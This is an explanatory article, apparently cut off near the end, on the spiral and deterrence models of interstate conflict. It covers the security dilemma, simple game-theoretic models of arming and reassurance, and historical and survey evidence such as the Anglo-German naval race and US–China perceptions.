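# Spiral and Deterrence Models of Conflict and the Case for Reassurance

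## Background: the security dilemma and the origin of the two models

The spiral model and the deterrence model are two accounts in international relations of how rivalry between states turns into war. In the spiral model, a state that threatens and arms against a fearful rival makes it more hostile. The rival's response then alarms the first state, and the two can end up fighting over a modest quarrel. In the deterrence model, a state that makes concessions to an ambitious rival looks weak to it, so the rival keeps asking for more until it asks for something the state will fight to keep. The spiral model is therefore used to argue for conciliation, and the deterrence model for firmness. The American political scientist Robert Jervis compared the two in the third chapter of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), and scholars have used his terms in the debate since.

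Writers in this field often describe states as fearing or wanting things. This is shorthand for the leaders who make the decisions and for what those leaders believe about their counterparts abroad.

### Anarchy and the security dilemma

States live in anarchy, which in international relations means only that no authority above them can make and enforce law. A government that wants only to keep what it has therefore cannot turn to a higher authority when a neighbour arms. It also cannot fully rely on the neighbour's promises, because leaders can change their minds or be replaced.

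The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that groups living alongside each other without being united under a higher authority have to worry about attack, so they gather power to escape the power of others. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst. Since no one in such a world ever feels entirely safe, the "vicious circle of security and power accumulation" begins, even if no one wants conquest. Herz thought human societies had faced the dilemma since the dawn of history, and that the nuclear standoff of his own day was its extreme form.

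The English historian Herbert Butterfield reached much the same conclusion in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, an essay he included in a 1951 book. He argued that people in the middle of a war see good men fighting bad ones, but later historians often find two governments that both inclined to peace and could not see that the other did too. He called the cause "Hobbesian fear", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. The reviewer in The Spectator's *Reviews of the Week* thought this view was almost too charitable, because the power of bad men is never negligible. The deterrence model is a more careful version of that objection.

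The standard definition of the security dilemma today comes from Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*: many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but states rarely have such purely defensive options. Between the world wars, Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Its prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, assured the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure, and he may well have meant it. But whatever Britain's intentions, a navy of that size could also raid coasts, cut trade and isolate colonies.

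### Two games

Jervis explained the dilemma with two games. In each, two sides, A and B, choose whether to cooperate (for example, disarm) or defect (arm). Each cell below gives A's ranking of the outcome and then B's, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

The stag hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing.

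| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

Two sides can fail to achieve mutual cooperation even when both prefer it to every other outcome. Suppose A values its four outcomes at 4, 3, 2 and 1, from best to worst, and thinks B will cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A on average, and defecting is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so cooperating is better for A when *p* is above one half. If the worst outcome, being unarmed against an armed rival, means conquest and is valued at −5 instead of 1, A must be more than seven-eighths sure that B will cooperate before it disarms, even though it values peace as much as before. This is why Jervis held that fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma most strongly.

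In the prisoner's dilemma one ranking changes. Each side now likes best of all to defect while the other cooperates.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

With the same four values, defecting beats cooperating by one point at every level of *p*, so in a single round no amount of trust makes cooperation the better choice. Both sides defect and do worse than if both had cooperated. Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile, because a side that defects now risks losing the benefits of cooperation in later rounds.

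In the stag hunt, a player's only reason to defect is fear that the other player will, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma a player also gains by defecting against a partner who cooperates. So a leader who asks whether a rival is frightened or ambitious is asking, roughly, which game's payoffs describe the rival's preferences.

Officials sometimes reason this way on paper. Jervis found a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It considered what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it concluded that Britain should build. It left out the case of mutual cooperation, in which neither country built.

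Jervis argued in 1978 that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two conditions. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to take territory or to hold it. The second is whether others can tell a state's defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones. When defence is at least as strong as offence and others can tell them apart, a state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours, and states content with what they have can recognise each other.

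### How the two models arose

Jervis's chapter grew out of a Cold War argument about nuclear strategy, which the strategy scholar Lawrence Freedman reconstructs in an essay in *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (Immerman, Labrosse and Trachtenberg 2022). The deterrence theorists who became influential from the mid-1950s built their work around the game of Chicken, in which each side most wants to stand firm while the other backs down, but would rather back down than crash. The outcome depends on resolve, the willingness to bear costs, including war, rather than yield. A player can also gain from odd behaviour, such as cutting its own communication links or feigning a loss of control. These theorists reasoned mostly by deduction and from the standpoint of countries resisting change, and they generally assumed that the opponent was an aggressor who would probe for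 weakness.

Their critics, among them the psychologist Charles Osgood, saw a self-fulfilling prophecy. In their view, Washington misread Moscow as aggressive and armed accordingly. Moscow saw this as a grave threat and built up its own forces, which confirmed Washington's original assumption.

Jervis wrote in *How I Got Here* (Jervis, 2020) that he entered this dispute with a strong bias toward deterrence. Around 1964 he attended a conference at Berkeley where Thomas Schelling, the economist whose work shaped deterrence theory, and Anatol Rapoport, a game theorist critical of it, both gave public talks. He recalled in *An Interview with Robert Jervis* (Jervis and Gavin, 2019) that he came away thinking the two men disagreed about the Soviet Union, and about how threats or conciliation would affect it, rather than about general theories of the world.

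Jervis never accepted that the conflict with the Soviet Union was unreal, but he thought critics were right that deterrence theorists had assumed Soviet hostility without demonstrating it. He had no access to the material that might have settled the matter, so he turned to the more general question of how states perceive one another, which led to his 1976 book.

Neither model was entirely new. Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler, who also wrote for the collection by Immerman and colleagues, trace the spiral model to Butterfield's Hobbesian fear. They trace the deterrence model to Herz's 1959 concession that the security dilemma could not explain every conflict. Nazi Germany, for example, acted from ambition, which called for deterrence.

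Jervis added the symmetry between the two models. Each explains war by a mistake about the other side, and the mistakes run in opposite directions. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, list one false belief in the spiral model and two in the deterrence model. In a spiral, a state punishes its rival expecting better behaviour, but the rival behaves worse. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions expecting them to satisfy its rival, but they do not. The rival then wrongly expects the concessions to continue, dismisses the state's later threats as bluff, and pushes too far.

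In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) calls the spiral model the "World War I model", after the crisis of 1914, and the deterrence model the "World War II model", whose standard example is the concession to Hitler at Munich in 1938. He did not think the cases fitted the models very well. He argued that war with Hitler would have come even if each side had read the other correctly, and that the judgments of intention before 1914 may have been broadly accurate. The examples stuck anyway, and much of the later debate has been about whether a given situation resembles 1914 or 1938.

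Sources differ on what "spiral model" means. Jervis told Wheeler in 2014 that he thought of the spiral model and the security dilemma as the same thing. Some teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the name only for conflicts driven by misperception, and treat "tragic" spirals, which come from security competition, as a separate category. The distinction matters in practice because better information might end a spiral of misperception, but two states that understand each other perfectly may still have conflicting security needs.

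### A quarrel about intentions

By 1988 Jervis had published his Berkeley conclusion. He wrote that the heated argument between the two camps was less about rival theories than about what particular states wanted, what risks they would take to expand, and how they would respond to threats and conciliation. If so, both camps can be right, but about different rivals. British policy toward Germany in the 1930s would have suited a Germany content with the status quo, but it failed because Britain was dealing with Hitler.

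Later writers call the two kinds of rival security-seeking and greedy states, terms that Booth and Wheeler credit to the political scientist Charles Glaser. A security-seeking state would expand or arm only to protect what it has, while a greedy state will run risks to expand for reasons other than security. A greedy state may also be insecure, and Jervis thought a state's aims could vary by issue and over time.

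One cannot tell from the course of events which kind of rival a state is facing. Tension between the United States and Japan rose throughout the 1930s, as it would in a spiral, and ended with an American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor. Jervis denied that the spiral model explained this, because Japan preferred the risk of defeat to giving up its dominance of China, and the United States preferred war to a Japanese success there. The exchange of threats mostly exposed a conflict that already existed. Historians have disagreed in the same way about the Seven Years' War. Patrice Higonnet held that nobody wanted it and that the British and French governments accidentally escalated a trivial dispute into war. Geoffrey Blainey replied that mastery of North America was at stake from the start, and that the early moves were small only because each side expected an easy win.

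Understanding a state's motives does not always change the threat it poses. In 1799 the French government wanted to keep the gains of the Revolution and sought no new conquests, but it believed that only an offensive could protect them. Jervis observed that this defensive motive made no difference to France's neighbours. A security-seeking state that sees no way to be safe except by invading other countries poses much the same military problem as a greedy one, unless somebody can show it another way.

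Jervis never settled on either model. Studying the historical cases made him more sympathetic to the spiral model than he had been at the start. Yet in the early 2000s he published an article that asked whether the Cold War had been a security dilemma and concluded that it had not. The historian Francis Gavin writes in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* that this conclusion stunned him. In 2020 Jervis described his conclusions as still fluid.

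### Deterrence, reassurance, appeasement and costly signals

The deterrence model is narrower than deterrence theory, and people who confuse the two misunderstand each other. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis writes that one actor deters another by convincing it that the expected punishment for an act outweighs the act's expected value. The expected punishment depends on how much harm the target thinks the other side can do and how likely it thinks the other side is to do it. It doesn't depend on why the target was tempted to act, so a frightened state may hold back from a first strike for the same reason an ambitious one does. The deterrence model adds a claim about how concessions affect an ambitious rival. One can therefore believe that nuclear weapons deter attack and still think that a particular concession would calm a particular rival. Jervis wrote simply of "deterrence" in 1976,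 and others introduced the label "deterrence model".

Reassurance is action meant to lower a rival's fear of attack or exploitation. In the stag hunt, it can work in two ways. A state can raise its rival's estimate of the chance that it will cooperate, as Nikita Khrushchev tried to do when he offered to withdraw Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962. He stressed to President Kennedy that the Soviet leaders were sane and knew they could not successfully attack the United States, so Washington had no reason to strike first. A state can also make its rival's worst outcome less terrible. Some American analysts argued around 1960 that both countries would be better off if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack.

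Appeasement means granting a rival's demands in the hope of satisfying it. The word once had no negative connotation, and Jervis still used it in that older sense when he wondered whether a different British policy might have appeased Germany before 1914. Appeasement overlaps with reassurance because a concession may also calm fears, but a state can reassure a rival without granting any of its demands.

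Both policies depend on knowing what the rival wants, but asking is of little use because a greedy state has every reason to give the same answer as a frightened one. The British often discussed asking Hitler what he wanted, and the United States did ask Stalin soon after the Second World War. Even private papers can mislead in this way. The historian Robert Seton-Watson believed that the most anti-Russian minister in the British cabinet of the 1870s would have calmed down if he could have read the tsar's telegrams to the Russian ambassador in London. But as Jervis pointed out, the telegrams would have proved nothing if the tsar had expected the British to read them, because he could have written them to deceive.

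A costly signal is meant to get around this. It reveals a state's motives because a state with other motives would lose too much by sending it. A security-seeking state loses relatively little by scrapping weapons that are useful mainly for invasion, while a would-be conqueror has to give up its plans. A rival can tell the two apart when its trust is worth more than the sacrifice to the security-seeking state but less than the sacrifice to the greedy one. Michael Spence, one of Schelling's doctoral students in economics, took an interest in Jervis's first book, on signalling and deception, and later won a Nobel Prize for his own work on signalling.

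## The spiral model: how fear turns defence into conflict

Two security-seeking states can come close to war through decisions that each looked prudent at the time. The spiral model explains how, and its explanation is easiest to follow through a single round of action and reaction.

### One turn of a spiral

Country A depends on seaborne trade. Its government decides that the navy is too small and orders ten warships. A's leaders know why they want the ships, but officials in country B do not. They see ten ships that could also blockade B's ports. Because an ambitious government would certainly have ordered the ships and a harmless one only might have, B's officials now think it more likely that A is ambitious, and they order twelve ships of their own.

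A's leaders know that A has no hostile intentions toward B, and they tend to assume that B's leaders know this too. They therefore infer that B built its twelve ships to gain something, not to protect itself. Jervis described this inference in 1976. It makes a spiral hard for the states involved to stop, because A's leaders treat B's fear as proof of ambition. They build more ships and perhaps issue a public warning. B's officials, who had only suspected A until then, can now cite these actions as a threat.

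Both countries have now spent a great deal of money and are less safe, and each sincerely believes the other started it. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, the economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) distinguish three problems that can arise here. Mistrust is B's doubt about what A wants. Misperception would be B mistaking a peaceful move for an aggressive one. Misunderstanding is A's ignorance of how its move looked to B.

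They find the same pattern in the dispute over Taiwan. At a security conference in 2022, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said that his country's policy on Taiwan had not changed and that China's had. The Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, there blamed Taiwanese independence forces and outsiders for changing the status quo. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited the island, most Americans thought the trip was consistent with existing policy, while China saw it as a major escalation.

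Spiral theorists warn that when firmness makes a rival more hostile, a government that already thinks the rival ambitious can easily conclude that it was not firm enough. It then sees the policy's failure as a reason to be firmer still, and nothing the rival does will correct the government's mistaken view of it.

Ordinary people also seem to become more hostile when they overhear the other side. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite a study by DellaVigna and colleagues of Croatian villages that happened to receive Serbian radio, whose nationalist programmes were meant for Serbs. In those villages, extreme Croatian nationalist parties won more votes and anti-Serbian graffiti was more common. In an experiment, Croatian students who listened to the same stations also became more hostile to Serbs.

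### Van Evera's three spirals

A's leaders made a mistake in the example, but a spiral can also happen without one. In *Three Types of Spirals*, the MIT political scientist Stephen Van Evera complains that Jervis never spelled out the elements of a spiral, and that research suffered as a result. He sorts spirals by cause because different causes need different remedies.

In a tragic spiral, A's government knows that its ships will alarm B, but it sees no other way to be safe. Better information cannot help, so the remedy has to be a change in circumstances, such as a weapon that protects A's trade without endangering B's coast. Some scholars doubt that such changes make much difference to great powers. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato (2026) argues that great powers are always in the security dilemma and that it nearly always makes them compete. If he is right, the tragic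 version of the spiral model supports conciliation less than people usually think, because even two peaceful great powers that understand each other would go on arming.

The other two types involve a blunder. In one, leaders believe that other states generally give in to threats, so when a threat makes the target more hostile, they conclude that the threat was too mild. Van Evera's examples include Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany, the Japanese wartime leader Hideki Tojo and the American general Curtis LeMay. His remedy is for governments to learn that threatened states resist, by arming and finding allies, more often than they submit.

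In the remaining type, leaders misread what the rival cares about, often because it does not occur to them that their own country is frightening. In 1950 American forces advanced through North Korea toward the Yalu river, on the Chinese border. The US government did not realise that China considered it vital to keep those forces away from its border. Leaders who believe a whitewashed history of their own country make the same kind of error, because they do not know what grievances their country has caused. They injure the rival without meaning to, and then its anger seems unprovoked. Van Evera recommends studying the rival's interests and perceptions, and being honest about one's own record.

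Van Evera expects a spiral to run more slowly, or not to start, when a government bullies its rival on purpose because it despises the rival as cowardly. If the rival fights back, the government knows that it provoked the response, and the response disproves its belief that the rival is cowardly.

Intuition may explain why leaders so often reach for threats. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer combined an experiment under time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, a text analysis of American foreign policy elites in the Cold War and a case study of Ronald Reagan. They found that quick, intuitive judgment favours retaliation and standing firm, while careful thought tends toward diplomacy. They think this intuition evolved because it solved real problems of deterrence. But it would mislead a leader who faces a frightened rival.

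### How much mistrust peace can survive

Acemoglu and Wolitzky turn the spiral model into a small game in which two states, A and B, each choose restraint or hostility. The game can be used to calculate how much suspicion makes hostility the better choice. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's mirror them.

| | B shows restraint | B is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | 1 | −*l* |
| **A is hostile** | *g* | 0 |

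A gets *g* by attacking a restrained rival and loses *l* if it shows restraint and B attacks. A normal state has *g* below 1, so it prefers peace to a successful attack, as in the stag hunt. But A believes with probability *m* that its rival is a "bad type", which is hostile whatever A does.

Suppose that a normal B will show restraint. If A does the same, it gets 1 with probability 1 − *m* and −*l* with probability *m*. If A attacks, it gets *g* with probability 1 − *m* and 0 otherwise. Restraint is therefore rational for A only if

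(1 − *m*) − *ml* ≥ (1 − *m*)*g*

Moving the *g* term to the left gives (1 − *m*)(1 − *g*) ≥ *ml*, and solving for *m* gives

*m* ≤ (1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *l*)

With *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1, the limit is 0.5/1.5, or one-third, so A will stay peaceful as long as the chance that B is a bad type is no higher than that. If a new weapon makes surprise attack more rewarding, so that *g* rises to 0.8, the limit falls to 0.2/1.2, or one-sixth. A state that is 80 percent sure its rival is a good type will now be hostile, even though it still likes peace best. Raising *l* also lowers the limit, just as a worse outcome for the unarmed side did in the stag hunt.

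A state can be above suspicion and still face conflict, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) point out in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, the published version of the chapter. Suppose everyone knows that A is normal, but A's doubts about B exceed the limit. A will be hostile. B trusts A's character completely, but it will foresee A's hostility and be hostile too. Even when both sides' doubts are below the limit, peace is possible but not certain, because hostility is still the best reply if each expects the other to be hostile.

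Moving in turn can make restraint safer. If B sees A's move before choosing its own, A can no longer catch B off guard and so loses the prize *g* for attacking. With *g* = 0.5, *l* = 1 and a 5 percent chance that B will mistake restraint for hostility, A can open with restraint as long as *m* is below about 47 percent, compared with 33 percent when both move at once. This advantage disappears if B misreads restraint often enough.

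### How small doubts multiply

If every state is either a normal or a bad type, and bad types are rare enough, a normal state has no need to arm. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that this may not hold when governments differ by degree.

Suppose that 1 percent of governments will arm whatever happens. Another 2 percent are so nervous that they will arm if there is a 1 percent risk that their rival will. They know about the first group, so they arm too, which raises the risk that any given rival will arm to 3 percent. Governments that would arm against a 3 percent risk then do so, and the reasoning continues until every government arms, although none has learned anything bad about its rival. The only equilibrium is an arms race with probability one, even though each government may be almost certain that its rival would prefer a world without the new weapons.

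The chain continues only if there are enough governments at each step who would arm. It stops early if nearly all governments would arm only against a serious risk. Baliga and Sjöström's condition is that governments differ widely enough, which means that each must be quite uncertain how strongly its rival feels about arming. Rivals that know each other's costs and politics well are therefore less exposed to this spiral.

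More surprisingly, they found that talk can break the chain even though nothing makes the talkers tell the truth. Talk can carry information because governments want to predict what the rival will do as well as to soothe it, and some want this certainty more than others. A very tough government will arm regardless. A normal one will arm only if it is almost sure that its rival will. A fairly tough one wants to match whatever the rival does, so it gains most from knowing what that will be. In equilibrium, the fairly tough government talks like a hawk, which makes the rival likelier to arm but removes the uncertainty. The very tough and the normal governments both talk like doves. If very tough governments are rare, such talk reduces the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero.

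Reassuring statements are hard to interpret because the most peaceful governments and the most dangerous ones both make them.

Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, are more pessimistic about talk, finding that talking first does not help in many versions of their game. Two countries are unsure whether technology favours attack, which would put them in a prisoner's dilemma, or defence, which would put them in a stag hunt. Each gets its own slightly inaccurate estimate of defence's advantage. Cooperation never starts if a country must be more than half sure that its rival will cooperate before it will do so itself. If there were a lowest estimate at which any country would cooperate, a country with that estimate would think its rival's estimate about as likely to be lower as higher. A rival with a lower estimate would not cooperate, so the country would not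 be sure enough to cooperate either. That estimate therefore cannot be the lowest at which a country would cooperate, and the same argument rules out every other candidate. Cooperation fails even when both countries are certain that they are in a stag hunt and certain that the other is certain, because doubt remains at some higher level of what each knows about the other's knowledge.

Real leaders do not reason through ten layers of belief, and Acharya and Ramsay treat the layers as a metaphor for deep suspicion. The two papers show only that talk is more likely to help when the doubt concerns the rival's motives than when both sides are unsure what their weapons can do.

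### Can arming raise fear without any bias?

Many accounts attribute spirals to psychological bias, which invites the objection that better-trained officials would avoid them. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (1997) showed that even perfectly rational states can grow more afraid as they arm.

In his model, each state is either security-seeking or greedy. Each also receives imperfect private intelligence about the other, which leaves it either trusting or fearful. So B knows neither what A wants nor how much A fears B. In the equilibrium that produces a spiral, every kind of state arms except a trusting security seeker.

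Suppose B initially thinks there is a 25 percent chance that A is greedy, and that a security-seeking A is as likely to be fearful as trusting. Out of 1,000 possible versions of A, 250 are greedy and arm, 375 are fearful security seekers and arm, and 375 are trusting security seekers and do not arm. If B sees A arm, it can rule out the trusting versions. Of the 625 that remain, 250 are greedy, so B now puts the chance that A is greedy at 40 percent. B has made no error, but its suspicion now exceeds the one-third limit in the earlier example.

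B can learn something from seeing A arm only because trusting security seekers hold back in this equilibrium, while fearful ones arm. A's restraint can also reassure B, because only a trusting security seeker holds back. Kydd found that weak states, and states that would lose a lot from arms races and war, are especially likely to hold back to show that they mean no harm.

Kydd's theory also implies that spirals, though possible, explain few conflicts. In his 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, he concluded that tragic spirals between two security seekers are "likely to be a small proportion of observed conflicts, especially as information improves". Even poor intelligence is right more often than it is wrong, so states reach correct beliefs more often than false ones. An official who sees two hostile states should therefore suspect that at least one of them really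 is greedy.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this conclusion depends on playing the game only once or twice. In their model, two states meet repeatedly and take turns going first, and neither can see when the other has misread it. Suppose the payoffs are the same as before (*g* = 0.5, *l* = 1), each side begins with a 10 percent suspicion of the other, and 5 percent of restrained moves look hostile.

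1. A shows restraint, and B misreads it as hostility. A bad type would always look hostile and a normal one would do so only 5 percent of the time, so B's suspicion jumps from 10 percent to 69.
2. On its turn to go first, B is hostile.
3. A cannot tell whether B misread A, whether A has just misread B, or whether B is bad. It allows for an innocent explanation, but its suspicion still rises to 53 percent. That is above the 47 percent limit for going first with restraint.
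4. A is hostile. B expected this from either type of A, so it learns nothing new and stays hostile as well.

Two normal states are now permanently in conflict because of one mistake that neither can identify. If both could see that B had misread the first move, A would excuse B's hostility and keep trying, and they would eventually reach peace with probability one. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that helping countries recognise each other's misreadings may be among the most valuable things international organisations do.

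In another version of the model, states remember only the latest move, like generations that inherit a feud without knowing how it began. These states periodically try peace again, because once there have been many chances for an accident to start a conflict, the conflict is only weak evidence that the other side is bad. With the numbers above, they try every three rounds. If misreadings become five times rarer, at 1 percent, they wait twelve rounds, because an apparent attack is now stronger evidence against the other side. The share of rounds with some hostility therefore falls only from about 10 percent to about 6, and it does not reach zero however rare misreadings become. Reducing mistrust as well as misreadings would make the conflicts disappear.

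This reply removes Kydd's guarantee, but it does not show that tragic conflicts are common. The states in these repeated games care only about the current round. A more patient state might accept one bad round to find out whether its rival is normal, which would open a way out of the trap. Historical evidence is needed to establish how many real conflicts are tragic.

### The Anglo-German naval race and 1914

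The most common example is the naval race between Britain and Germany. *Stabilizing Great-Power Rivalries* (Mazarr, Charap and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US Army by the research organisation RAND, divides the rivalry into periods of limited hostility until 1889, German challenge from 1890 to 1904, and "brittle peace" from 1905 to 1913.

Germany began to build a large battle fleet with its navy laws of 1898 and 1900. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme, wanted a fleet strong enough that Britain would not risk fighting it and would treat Germany with more respect. His reasoning was close to the blunder about threats that Van Evera describes. Britain depended on the sea for its food and trade, and it responded by building faster. In 1906 it launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made older ones obsolete, and Germany began building its own. In 1909, during a public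 scare about the pace of German construction, Britain decided on eight new battleships in a single year. By then it had also settled its colonial quarrels with France and Russia, and Germans complained of encirclement. Some German leaders feared that the Royal Navy would destroy their fleet in harbour without warning, as it had attacked Copenhagen in 1807.

Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary at the time, later gave an account that closely fits the spiral model. As Acemoglu and Wolitzky summarise it, each side saw the other's arming as hostile, which led to a faster arms race, a web of alliances and aggressive posturing.

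In 1912 the British hoped that friendly and frank conversation might end the naval competition, and Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913 in which neither side would build warships. Germany took a hard line and building continued. Baliga and Sjöström contrast this with 1935, when Britain tried much the same approach and Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35 percent of the British one, in a treaty that Hitler did not intend to respect. Germany was building in both periods, but the more dangerous government was the one that talked softly, much as in their model.

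The spiral model explains the outbreak of war in 1914 more by fear of a first strike than by naval buildup. Jervis argued that each continental power believed striking first would bring a major military advantage, so even a country content with the status quo felt great pressure to attack. In the game, this means *g* was close to 1. With *g* = 0.95 and *l* = 1, a suspicion of 5 percent is enough to rule out restraint. Baliga and Sjöström add that if the advantage is larger still, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, where calming fears no longer helps.

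The main objection is that Germany wanted the war, or at least had aims it could achieve only through war. The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders sought dominance in Europe and were ready to fight for it. In *War of Illusions* he drew attention to a December 1912 meeting between the Kaiser and his military chiefs, at which the chief of the general staff favoured war sooner rather than later. Other historians reply that little followed from the meeting, and many still hold that Europe's leaders stumbled into a war that none of them wanted on that scale. But Kydd, while formalising the spiral model, noted that many historians see aggressive motives among the continental powers before 1914.

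The naval race had cooled by 1913, when Germany was putting its money into its army, and the war began a year later with a crisis in the Balkans. The race may therefore explain why Britain saw Germany as a threat and sided with France better than it explains why the war began.

On balance, the naval race is good evidence that threats meant to produce respect can produce hostility instead. But Germany's leaders seem to have been both frightened and ambitious, so the race is poor evidence that two states seeking only security can destroy each other by accident. Mazarr and colleagues compiled a list of major rivalries from 1816 to 2010 and found no variable that clearly and consistently predicted which ones would lead to war, so a larger sample does not settle the matter either.

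### Security dilemma thinking in the United States and China

Historians have to infer what dead leaders believed about their rivals, but survey researchers can ask people directly, and several have done so in the two countries where the answer now matters most.

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, ran paired survey experiments with members of the public in China and the United States. They tested whether people fail to realise how their own country's defensive actions look to the other side, and whether prompting them to take the other side's point of view helps. They found evidence of security dilemma thinking among individuals, especially Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people preferred, but it often led them to favour escalation instead of cooperation, depending on what they already believed.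 Kertzer and his coauthors conclude that scholars have overstated the soothing effects of empathy. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on American and Chinese habits of perception, also warns of the risks of using perspective taking to correct misperception.

*How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (Bell and Quek, 2025) tested other remedies by surveying both publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. The surveys prompted some respondents to think about one of four things that scholars expect to ease the dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic interdependence, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side's fears feed the other's. None of the prompts easily reduced the sense of threat.

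Members of the public do not make military decisions, and a survey prompt is much weaker than years of diplomacy. But leaders and the public may differ less than they seem to. In a separate analysis of 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both elites and ordinary people, Kertzer found that political scientists overstate the differences in how the two groups make decisions. He and other colleagues also found that groups are as prone as individuals to several biases that favour hawkish choices, so having advisers does not protect leaders much from these biases.

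The result about empathy casts doubt on Van Evera's proposed remedy of seeing the world through the rival's eyes. The spiral game suggests one reason this can fail, which is that A should be hostile whenever it expects B to be hostile, whatever B's motive. An American who comes to understand that China is frightened may feel more sympathy for it and still expect it to arm.

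## The deterrence model: how concessions invite aggression

The deterrence model assumes a rival whose leaders want something that belongs to others, know that nobody is planning to attack them, and watch to see how much their opponents will tolerate. *Rational Appeasement* (Treisman, 2004) collects early versions of the argument that concessions invite aggression, and then disputes it. In Thucydides's history, Pericles warns the Athenians that if they give in to a Spartan ultimatum, they will immediately face a bigger demand, because the Spartans will think they gave in out of fear. Machiavelli wrote that a ruler who yields to a threat to avoid war usually gets the war anyway, and also loses supporters, who come to think him weak. Winston Churchill compared the appeaser to a man who feeds a crocodile and hopes that it will eat him last.

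People who hold this view can hate war as much as anyone. They think resisting an ambitious rival is easiest early, before it has gained strength and confidence, and that a state that makes clear what it will fight for spares both sides a misjudgement. They also think firmness carries little risk, because threats cannot set off a spiral of fear in a rival that is not afraid, and a rival that was only probing will stop.

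### Five premises

Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, identifies five premises behind the model.

1. The adversary is highly expansionist, or greedy.
2. The two sides have few interests in common.
3. The adversary understands that the defender is no threat to it.
4. The adversary reads concessions as weakness.
5. A state's credibility on one issue carries over to others.

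The deterrence model depends heavily on the adversary knowing that the defender is harmless. If it already knows this, it learns nothing from reassurance, and a concession can only reveal how little the defender wants to fight. If it does not know this, the defender's firmness may frighten it, as the spiral model describes.

The premise about credibility raises the stakes of small disputes. A government that accepts this premise will fight for a worthless strip of land because it thinks it is also defending all its other commitments. In the spiral model, as Glaser notes, a state's credibility on one issue depends little on its credibility on another, so it can concede the land with little risk to its other commitments.

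### Two mistakes, one after the other

When a defender makes a concession, mistakenly expecting it to satisfy the rival, it leads the rival to wrongly dismiss later warnings as bluff. According to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, an aggressor usually knows that it is an aggressor and assumes that everyone else knows too. It therefore concludes that the defender acted out of fear, since nobody would knowingly make concessions to an aggressor out of goodwill.

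Suppose a rival doesn't know how much of a disputed territory the defender would give up before fighting, and considers every limit from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. It therefore sees a 50 percent chance of getting half the territory without a war. It asks for 30 percent and gets it. Now it thinks the limit must be between 30 and 100 percent, so it raises its estimate of the chance of getting half to 50/70, or about 71 percent.

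But perhaps the defender would have given up the 30 percent whatever its breaking point, because it thought this would settle the matter for good. In that case the concession carried no information about its resolve. The rival believes that demanding half carries a 29 percent risk of war, when the risk is still 50 percent.

Concessions can also invite aggression by making a rival stronger, even if its opinion of the defender's courage does not change. Some gains are cumulative, meaning that whoever holds them can use them to take more. In the words of the MIT notes, the rival's appetite grows "because its ability to eat will grow". For example, a rival might value a further conquest at 100, expect to lose 50 by fighting for it, and have a 40 percent chance of winning. War is then worth 40 − 50 = −10, so the rival does not attack. If the defender hands over a province with steelworks and a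 fortified mountain border, and this raises the rival's chance of winning to 60 percent, war is worth 60 − 50 = +10.

### Arms races as a test of strength

Kydd's spiral model, discussed in the previous section, is about states that doubt each other's motives. Kydd (2000), in *Arms Races and Arms Control*, models the hawks' view, which game theorists had mostly neglected. In this model, two states want opposite things and both know it, but the defender is unsure how rich the challenger is, and so how long it could sustain a build-up.

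The challenger first demands a bigger share of whatever is in dispute, and the defender accepts or refuses. Both then choose how much to arm. They bargain again, and after that either can attack.

Suppose, for example, that two states each hold half of a territory, and war would cost each the equivalent of a tenth of it. If their forces are equal, the challenger can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from a war, so it prefers to keep its half. If it builds enough weapons to raise its chance of winning to 80 percent, and we ignore the cost of those weapons for now, war is worth 0.7 to the challenger and 0.1 to the defender. The defender will then accept any deal that leaves it at least 0.1, so the challenger can get 0.9 without fighting.

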